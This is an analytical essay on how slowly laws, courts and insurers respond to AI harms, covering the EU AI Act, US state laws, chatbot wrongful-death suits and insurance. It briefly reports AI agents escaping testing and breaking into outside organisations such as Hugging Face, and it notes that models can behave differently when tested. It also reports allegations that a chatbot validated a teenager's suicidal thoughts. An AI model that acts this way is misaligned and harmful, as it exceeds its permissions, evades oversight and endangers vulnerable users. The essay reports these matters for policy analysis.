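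In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council followed on 29 June. The amending law entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the main high-risk duties would have started to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement mainly to the late standards and the late creation of national authorities to supervise and assess the systems.

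The table shows what applies in December 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems come from a Council statement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Applies |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None; added in 2026 | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
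| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | Applies; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | Applies; some older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

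The Act deals with many harms at once, so it has no single loop time. Recruitment software is the clearest example. In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants because it marked down women's CVs. Amazon said its recruiters had never relied on the tool, which makes this a near miss, but the report was an early and widely read warning. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission accepted that recruitment software could perpetuate discrimination.

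| Period | Delay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 to April 2021 | Attribution | 30 months |
| April 2021 to August 2024 | Decision | 39 months |
| August 2024 to August 2026 | Compliance, as planned | 24 months |
| August 2026 to December 2027 | Compliance, added by the postponement | 16 months |

That adds up to just over nine years, not counting the time until discrimination measurably falls. If use of such software doubled every twenty months and harm per use stayed the same, monthly harm would grow by about 74% during the postponement alone.

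Some critics are less concerned about the delay than about the content of the rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment made few substantive changes, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, starting on time would have imposed the wrong duties sooner. But the postponement has also left applicants without the Act's protection and companies unsure what they must do.

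### Europe's first enforcement

Enforcement came faster for general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. By then, ChatGPT's weekly users had grown about tenfold since negotiators agreed on the rules in December 2023. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

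The office used its powers quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models. It has also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, during the summer. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

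Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first test of the Act, but it is not yet clear that the Act covers what happened. The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to testing. If that argument prevails, the EU would have to amend the Act again to cover escapes of this kind, and a new decision delay would begin.

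### A ban in eleven months

The EU can legislate faster than this. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, made sexualised images of large numbers of real women and some children. Parliament and the Council agreed on a ban in May, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 2 December. The ban covers systems made to produce such images, and general image generators whose providers could foresee them and took no adequate measures to prevent them.

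Three things helped. The images were public, so nobody had to search for the harm or argue about its cause. The law postponing the high-risk duties was already going through Parliament, so legislators could add the ban to it. The ban was also popular. Pisonero Hernández reports that the Greens and the Left welcomed it, although they accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail" in reopening the Act.

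The eleven months, however, are counted from a scandal. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude was already turning photographs of women into fake nudes. Its makers withdrew it within days of a press report, but copies spread. Counted from then, the ban took seven and a half years. The signal and the cause were clear almost from the start, so most of that time was decision delay.

### Washington and the states

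In the United States, state legislatures have passed most of the binding rules on frontier AI. California's legislature received its first frontier AI bill in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, and the narrower SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will license organisations to verify AI risks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

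These laws may not last, because the federal government can override state law, a power called pre-emption. AI companies and their allies argue that fifty sets of rules for one product are unworkable. Opponents reply that Congress would remove the only binding rules without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would instead set a federal minimum and let states go further. A company that expects a weaker federal law to replace California's has a reason to put off spending on compliance, so the dispute can delay compliance further even while the state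 law stands.

Federal agencies have relied on older powers. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, in an inquiry that began in the summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which dates from the 1930s, so it started within months of the incidents without waiting for Congress. But subpoenas only gather evidence, and the Rite Aid case took more than three years to produce an order.

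The fastest American intervention was also the least orderly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, acting on national security grounds, used export controls, which govern what may leave the country, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. Such an order can stop a dangerous product almost at once, but it is hard for other developers to learn from because they cannot tell what Anthropic did wrong or what it changed.

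On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that those auditors should expect are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

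Three months from signature to a first deadline is quick compared with any statute, but a voluntary commitment binds nobody, so it does not end the decision delay. Kornbluh, a former US diplomat who wants binding rules, points out that the industry has been promising to police itself since a summit in Seoul in 2024. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed firmer self-regulation through an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that the stockbrokers' body works only because it enforces federal law and a government agency supervises it. No such law backs the Accord yet, but the Accord could still shorten the detection delay if the auditors publish what they find.

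### Thirteen years of talks on weapons

International rules are slower still. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding, under a United Nations arms convention in November 2013. They agreed to start drafting rules on 21 November 2026, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two more years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so one determined government can hold up all the others.

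| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT | Data leak | Order | 10 days |
| China's generative AI rules | ChatGPT's release | Rules take effect | 8 months |
| EU ban on "nudification" | Grok scandal | Ban takes effect | 11 months |
| California's SB 53 | First bill | Law takes effect | 23 months |
| FTC order against Rite Aid | Press report | Order | 41 months |
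| EU rules on general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release | Enforcement powers begin | 44 months |
| EU duties for recruitment software | Proposal | Duties begin | 79 months, if the new date holds |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | First agreement to talk | Agreement to draft rules | 13 years |

These times are measured from different starting events, so small differences between them are not meaningful. Large differences depend mostly on how many parties had to agree. One authority with existing powers acted in days, while the weapons talks needed the consent of every participating government.

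### Is the trouble old law or too little law?

Ramzanali and Lenhart blame what they call "regulatory debt". Programmers build up technical debt when they take shortcuts to ship software on time, which makes each new feature harder to build. They argue that governments similarly build up regulatory debt when they stretch laws written for other industries instead of passing laws suited to new technologies. The United States never properly regulated the markets for personal data, cloud computing and search on which AI companies depend. Rules for a handful of frontier developers would leave those problems in place. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, transparency, competition and data.

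Dickinson argues, contrary to the regulatory debt view, that general law already reaches most AI harms. The cases in this section give some support to both views. Italy could suspend ChatGPT in ten days because the EU had passed a broad data protection law years before OpenAI released the chatbot. Existing law worked well in that case, but Italy also had little regulatory debt. American regulators have no general federal privacy law to use in the same way.

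Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in Europe and the United States, whether or not AI is involved, but rejected applicants lack proof. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, also using hiring as its example, notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they struggle to show that it treated them unfairly. The Act's duties for high-risk systems would make providers keep records and test for bias. These duties would mainly help regulators enforce the existing ban, rather than forbid anything new.

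The export-control order supports the debt argument best. Officials feared that a model was dangerous but had no law that let them examine whether it was safe, so they used a law that controls who may receive it. Fraud and injury law mostly applies after someone has been harmed, so it gives little help to a government that wants to inspect a model beforehand.

Existing law probably reaches most harms that have an identifiable victim, though often late and only when somebody can prove the case. New law is most needed where regulators must obtain records or test a system before harm occurs. Ramzanali and Lenhart are less convincing on speed. Although the EU has regulated personal data, online platforms and AI, its duties for recruitment software will take effect six and a half years after the proposal. A new American agency would also be slow. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection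 Bureau in July 2010, nearly two years after the worst of the financial crisis, and it opened a year later. If Congress created an AI agency in 2027, and it took a year to open and the GAO's average of four years to write a rule, the first rule would arrive in 2032. This delay is a good reason to begin soon and to keep enforcing existing laws in the meantime.

### What more staff could speed up

AI regulators are short of staff. The European unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. The drug agency deals with thousands of products and the testing centre with a few dozen models at most, but a 200-fold difference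 is hard to explain by that alone. A small office has to let some cases wait when it faces several developers at once.

More money and expertise would help most with technical work, such as writing standards, reading companies' documents and investigating incidents. Under the AI Act, the stated reason for the sixteen-month postponement was that the standards and the national authorities were both late. Paying more experts to draft standards full time might have avoided much of the postponement, but perhaps not all of it, because more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 and several parties in Parliament wanted looser rules anyway. The duties could also legally have started without the standards. Companies could have shown compliance in other ways, with more expense and less certainty, but legislators chose to spare them that.

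Senator Mark Kelly's framework, which Kornbluh describes, would give American agencies six months to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The European bodies took 41 months to publish their first standard. Kelly's process should be faster because it would rely on government scientists rather than committees, but six months looks optimistic.

Hiring more staff would only partly solve the problem of missing evidence. Extra staff could run more tests, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave safely in the laboratory but dangerously outside it. A larger agency also cannot observe harms that take years to develop, so regulators have to decide how much uncertainty about those harms to accept.

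Some procedures are slow because they protect people from bad decisions. Public comment lets companies point out mistakes before they become law, and lets people harmed by a product object to a weak rule. An agency that skips these steps may lose in court, as happened with the US asbestos ban, and have to start again. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, Parliament wanted to let the Commission add new areas to the high-risk list without a new law. Tekla Emborg argued in Verfassungsblog that this would let the rules adapt faster at some cost to democratic legitimacy, though Parliament and the Council could still have vetoed each change. The final Act lets the Commission add new uses only within the listed areas, so adding a new area requires the full legislative procedure.

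As Kornbluh notes, the US Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law, which makes it riskier for agencies to apply an old statute to a new technology. The Court has also let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so enforcement may change direction with each election. In December 2024, for example, the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. A year later, under a new administration, the agency cancelled the order as a burden on innovation, a reversal that a larger staff would not have prevented.

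Lobbying is hard to separate from honest disagreement. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. He has an obvious interest, but many people with nothing to gain share his view. France and Germany opposed binding rules on general-purpose models partly because they hoped to have successful AI companies of their own. Disclosing private contacts like Zuckerberg's would at least let voters see whose arguments officials heard.

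The EU took 39 months to decide on the AI Act's rules for recruitment software, and preparing to apply them will take another 40. More staff could have shortened the preparation, but could have done much less to speed up the decision, because governments and parties disagreed about how much risk to accept in return for faster growth. The same applies to federal pre-emption of state AI laws, where the states and the White House disagree about who should make the rules, and to autonomous weapons, which some of the most powerful governments want to remain free to use.

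## From injury to precedent: courts

Someone injured by an AI system can sue without waiting for governments to agree on new rules, because the judge has to apply the law that already exists. But the outcome protects other users only if it makes the company or its competitors change their products.

### How a claim moves through an American court

Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his parents believe it encouraged him. They have to find the conversations and then hire a lawyer, who files a complaint setting out their allegations. The company usually replies with a *motion to dismiss*, arguing that the parents would have no legal claim even if every allegation were true. If the judge rejects the motion, *discovery* begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer questions under oath. A trial follows unless the judge can decide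 the case on undisputed facts. The losing side can appeal, and the parties can settle at any point.

Much of the attribution delay occurs during the lawsuit, because the trial is largely about whether the chatbot caused the death. The decision delay lasts until judgment, or longer if an appeals court suspends the judgment.

In the year to September 2025, the median civil trial in a US federal court began 34.8 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3*. The median was 28.6 months for trials before a judge alone and 37.0 for jury trials. It was under 16 months in eastern Virginia and almost 67 in eastern California. The newer U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* gives a median of 33.7 months for the year to June 2026, down slightly from a peak of 35.7 in 2023 but up from 28.3 in 2021. These figures exclude state courts, which hear most injury claims. Chatbot use is doubling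 every twenty months, so monthly harm could more than triple between filing and a typical federal trial.

Few civil cases reach trial. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* counts 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, of which 1,462, or one in 243, ended at trial. One Florida district distorts this share because it closed 148,428 of the cases, mostly claims over military earplugs. Without that district, the share is one in 142.

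### What settlements leave undecided

A settlement is often the best result for the family, who get paid sooner and avoid the risk of losing, and it spares the company a public defeat. But it contains no legal reasoning that a later court could follow, and its terms are often secret.

Verdicts are not much better as precedent. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google showed other families that they could win, but it did not bind any other court. Trial judges' rulings do not bind other judges either. In the American system, only appeals courts set binding precedent, which they can do without a trial when someone appeals a dismissal. The shortage of appeals therefore matters more than the shortage of trials.

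In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, filed the first wrongful death suit over an AI chatbot, against the company, its founders and Google. According to slides from George Mason University (2026), the company's two main defences were that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, as it protects songs and video games, and that product liability law does not cover services or intangible ideas.

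The second defence matters because it changes what a claimant has to prove. If a chatbot is a product, a family can win by showing that a design defect caused the death, but if it is a service, they generally also have to show that the company was careless. Courts had mostly held that software is not a product. But in May 2025, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as one because the complaint blamed its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). She let most of the claims proceed and rejected the free speech argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She also kept the founders in the case, which Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project thought especially notable.

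In January 2026, less than two years after the death, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. That was quick for a case of this kind, but no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive, but OpenAI is now contesting the same question from the beginning in San Francisco.

### Does repeated litigation improve the law?

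Some economists think judge-made law corrects itself. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued that people challenge bad rules in court more often than good ones, because bad rules cause larger losses. The bad rules then tend to disappear, even if no judge is trying to improve the law.

Suppose half of the legal rules set by courts are good. Each year people challenge 20% of the bad rules and 5% of the good ones, and judges decide every challenge by tossing a coin. Each year, then, 10% of the bad rules become good and 2.5% of the good rules become bad. The share of good rules rises towards 80%, closing half of the remaining gap about every five years.

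Now suppose that nine challenges in ten settle before a ruling. The share of good rules still climbs towards 80%, but on these invented numbers, closing half of the gap takes 55 years, more than ten times as long as it would without settlements.

Settlements could also change which precedents courts set. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a company facing many similar claims can settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Appeals courts would then hear a selection of cases that favours the company.

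Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer gave another reason for optimism in 2007. Appeals courts seldom overrule an earlier decision. They usually *distinguish* it, by finding a fact in the new case that justifies a different result. A court might hold a chatbot company liable for encouraging a child's suicide, and a later court might decline to extend that liability to a case involving an adult who had deliberately disabled the safeguards. Each distinction adds a relevant fact to the rule, so the law improves on average even if individual judges are biased.

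Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether this happens using the economic loss rule, under which nobody can sue for negligence over a purely financial loss. If a badly installed window lets in rain, the owner can sue the builder for negligence over ruined furniture, but not over the cost of refitting the window, which she may be able to claim under her contract. They read all 461 state appeal decisions they could find that applied the rule to construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. They recorded whether each court made an exception and whether most other states recognised it.

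Courts did not settle on the strict rule, or on the rule with a standard set of exceptions, as they should have if the law were improving. Their decisions moved somewhat closer together for the first 25 years, but then courts began creating exceptions that few other states accepted. Over time, some states applied the rule more often and others less. Courts reached opposite results in cases that looked nearly identical, and the relative economic power of the two sides influenced the results.

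One rule cannot settle the matter, and Niblett and colleagues chose one on the disputed border between contract and negligence. They expect courts to agree faster on less controversial questions, and they concede that judges may have seen relevant facts missing from their data. But construction changed little in those 36 years, which should have made agreement easier than it will be for AI. Decisions were also infrequent, averaging about one per state every four years.

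Whether a chatbot is a product is a similar borderline question, and state courts will decide most of it. The economic loss rule could also directly affect people harmed by AI. A user who loses money after following a chatbot's bad tax advice has suffered a purely financial loss, so her chance of winning a negligence claim may depend on where she lives.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) allege that GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT, made him psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The parents' claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

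OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. In a filing that November, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides rely on the same chat history, which is a far better record than most injury cases have but cannot show what Adam would have done without the chatbot.

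Other families soon sued too. In November 2025, lawyers for seven more claimants asked California's courts to coordinate the cases before one judge, in what became proceeding JCCP 5431. The lawyers argued in their petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), that the cases involved the same company and the same version of its product. They also argued that separate judges would duplicate work and might contradict one another, since there were hardly any appeal rulings to guide them. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, presumably because they had sued first and had the most to lose by waiting for the others.

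On 3 February 2026 the court coordinated twelve cases and paused them until a judge was available. During the pause, nobody could ask the court to resolve a discovery dispute or rule on whether the complaints were legally sound. By late July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers told the new judge, Ethan Schulman, that the number could reach 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August he appointed lead lawyers for the families and warned them against "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

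By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI maintains that it is a service. Almost 20 months after Adam's death, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. If the Raines' case took 37 months, the federal median for jury trials, it would reach a jury in September 2028.

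Coordination has probably slowed the Raines' case, but it may help the later families, who can share one set of documents and expert witnesses. It should also produce a single ruling in San Francisco on the product question, and a California appeals court could then review that ruling for the whole state.

### The product left before the ruling

OpenAI has already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It first did so in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored the model after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its conversational style. It withdrew GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, ten days after the coordination order, as it had announced in January (OpenAI, 2026). The company presented this as the retirement of several older models. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

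GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, so a court order to redesign it would protect very few people now. A ruling could still matter if later models share the features the families object to, such as flattery and imitation of human emotion, and one of the newer suits suggests they might. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, two months after the model was withdrawn. His family's complaint alleges that the chatbot romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he spoke of suicide. No court has tested those allegations, but if they are true, withdrawing GPT-4o did not remove the fault.

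### Nine states and a federal court

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but that each state filed in its own courts. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

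This approach could avoid the hardest part of the Raines' case, which is proving that ChatGPT caused one particular death. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can focus on what the company said and knew. The states can also ask for orders and penalties that cover all their residents. Even so, their federal case against Meta took 34 months from filing to settlement. At that pace, the October suits would end in August 2029.

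Federal judges are also hearing related claims. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over two deaths because the California proceeding would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). With so many courts involved, one slow judge cannot delay every case, and a single early order might make OpenAI change its product everywhere. But the courts may disagree, as they did over the economic loss rule, and a company cannot easily follow contradictory rulings with one chatbot.

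### Six years to an appeal ruling

One of the first American appeal rulings on training AI came in a copyright case that took more than six years. In May 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up ROSS Intelligence, alleging that it had copied Westlaw's summaries of court cases to train a competing search tool. ROSS relied on *fair use*, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

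ROSS closed in January 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, but the case continued. In 2023 the trial judge decided that a jury should hear the fair use question, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Because the question was new and important, he let ROSS appeal before the rest of the case was finished. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed that the copying was not fair use. The Rio Times points out in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that the court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, so the fair use question remains open for generative AI.

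The ruling came almost 77 months after the suit and more than five years after the defendant had stopped trading. It binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, though other judges will still learn from its reasoning. It concerns a kind of product that chatbots have since overtaken. An appeals court might have ruled on generative AI sooner if Anthropic had not settled with a group of authors for $1.5 billion. A trial judge had ruled in that case in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review either point.

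### A court order in four days

Courts can also act within days. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

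A judge can issue a temporary order this quickly because it does not require deciding who is right. The judge considers how likely the claimant is to win and compares the harm she might suffer while waiting with the harm the order would do to the other side. Here the comparison was easy because locking one account would do OpenAI almost no harm, and the woman said she was in immediate danger. OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it says it first heard about the situation, so the order mostly prevented it from restoring access.

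The order was also narrow. It covered one man's account for 23 days, set no precedent and did not change ChatGPT's design. It came well after the alleged harm began. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and shut it down in August 2025, and that an employee restored it the next day. If so, the court order came eight months after OpenAI's own system flagged the account.

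Judges can order broader measures before a trial, but these take longer. Record companies sued the music-sharing service Napster in December 1999 and won a preliminary order against it the following July. An appeals court suspended the order within days but largely upheld it in February 2001, and Napster shut down that summer. By then its users were already moving to similar services. A judge asked to shut down a product used by millions has to consider all of them, so the defendant gets time to respond and the plaintiff needs stronger evidence.

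| Case | Filed | Furthest point by December 2026 | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe v. OpenAI | 9 April 2026 | Temporary order, 13 April 2026 | 4 days |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | under 15 months |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Coordinated with other suits, awaiting trial | 15 months so far |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | May 2020 | Appeal ruling, September 2026 | almost 77 months |
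| Eight states v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Early stages | under 2 months so far |

### How courts update their own rules

AI is also changing the evidence that courts receive, but a new federal rule of evidence takes years to adopt.

Suppose a party in a traffic case wants to use a program's estimate of a car's speed, taken from a blurred video. If a human expert gave the estimate, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the party to show that the estimate rested on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party who presents the program's output without an expert might avoid that test. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to the output.

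The judges, lawyers and academics who advise on these rules began discussing AI evidence in 2023. They published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. In May 2026 they held it back. Even if they had approved it that month, it could not have taken effect before December 2027, because a second committee would have had to consider it, followed by the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress.

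Some arguments support this caution. The US Justice Department opposed the rule when the committee voted to publish it, and existing rules already let judges exclude unreliable evidence. The committee had earlier kept a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve because few disputes about them had reached the courts. A rule written before those disputes arrive might address the wrong problem, and replacing it would mean repeating the same stages. In the meantime, judges will treat similar evidence differently.

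### Do lawsuits change behaviour before judgment?

Measuring courts by their judgments may make them look slower than they are. A company that is sued has to pay lawyers, hand over internal documents and answer questions from journalists and investors. It can avoid some of this, and some future claims, by fixing its product straight away.

The best evidence comes from Character.AI, which barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, thirteen months after Garcia sued and with no trial imminent. The change was expensive for an app popular with teenagers. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure, but they had prompted much of the news coverage.

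The evidence on OpenAI is less clear. The company launched parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and it told readers about the coordinated cases and promised stronger safeguards in the same update. But the largest improvement in ChatGPT's replies about self-harm coincided with the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nineteen days before the Raines filed, so their suit cannot have caused it. Garcia's suit might have contributed, since by then every chatbot company knew that a judge had let such a claim proceed. The smaller improvement that October came after the Raines sued, but OpenAI had commercial as well as legal reasons to want it.

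Expected damages alone are often too small to make a company change its product. Suppose a product injures a hundred people, each of whom loses $1 million. If one in ten sues and half of those win full compensation, the company expects to pay $5 million. It would save money by refusing a $20 million redesign that would have prevented $100 million of harm. Punitive damages and bad publicity can narrow the gap between the company's losses and its victims' losses. The gap is widest when victims cannot trace the harm, as with the rejected job applicants in the earlier example, who would never sue.

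Discovery can work faster than damages because it exposes what a company knew. In the Doe case the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the chat logs within eight days of the suit. Documents from one case can help the next claimant or give a regulator a reason to investigate. But judges often let companies keep them confidential, and a settlement can end discovery early. The February order also froze disputes over discovery in all twelve California cases. Companies that fear discovery may stop writing down their failures, as McGregor thinks AI companies already have.

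Fear of being sued can also make a company too cautious. A chatbot that ends every conversation at the first mention of suicide would be easy to defend in court, but it could leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. Most of these cases would never reach a jury, because it is much harder to sue over help that a chatbot withheld than over something it wrote.

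## What insurers can and cannot correct

Most businesses carry liability insurance, so when a company loses one of these lawsuits, its insurer may pay the damages. This gives the insurer a reason to make customers more careful before anyone sues. But insurance also weakens the customers' own reason to take care, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

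### How an insurer can reduce harm

Suppose a small firm runs an AI agent that answers patients' messages for clinics. Each year the agent has a 2% chance of injuring someone and causing a $5 million claim, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. The firm has only $500,000 to lose, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year. A safeguard costing $30,000 a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $50,000 of expected harm each year but save the firm only $5,000, so without insurance the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

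An insurer that covers the whole claim expects to pay out $100,000 a year. It can cut the premium by $50,000 if the firm installs the safeguard, which would save the firm more than the safeguard costs. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the firm again has no reason to install it. The firm also needs a reason to buy insurance that costs far more than its own expected loss. For example, clinics might refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers.

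Insurers can also make a safeguard a condition of cover, send inspectors, or make the customer pay the first part of each claim. They learn from claims as well. One firm like this would cause a serious injury about once in fifty years, but an insurer of a thousand such firms would see about twenty a year and could work out which safeguards prevent them.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers do much of the work of regulators and courts. They decide which precautions are worthwhile, check whether customers take them, and investigate what caused a loss. In 1896, for example, fire insurers founded the association behind America's fire codes, and car insurers fund the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington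 think tank CSIS.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, replied in 2022 that insurers often do the job badly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists some of the failures that sceptics have documented. Insurers have charged too little in order to win customers, and some have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. An insurer that pays for safety research also struggles to profit from it, because competitors can copy the results. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, says nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm, only how often and under what conditions it does.

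### Steam boilers and cyber insurance

Boilers exploded often in nineteenth-century America. In April 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. It spent much of its premium income on engineers who inspected the boilers it insured, because preventing explosions reduced the claims it had to pay.

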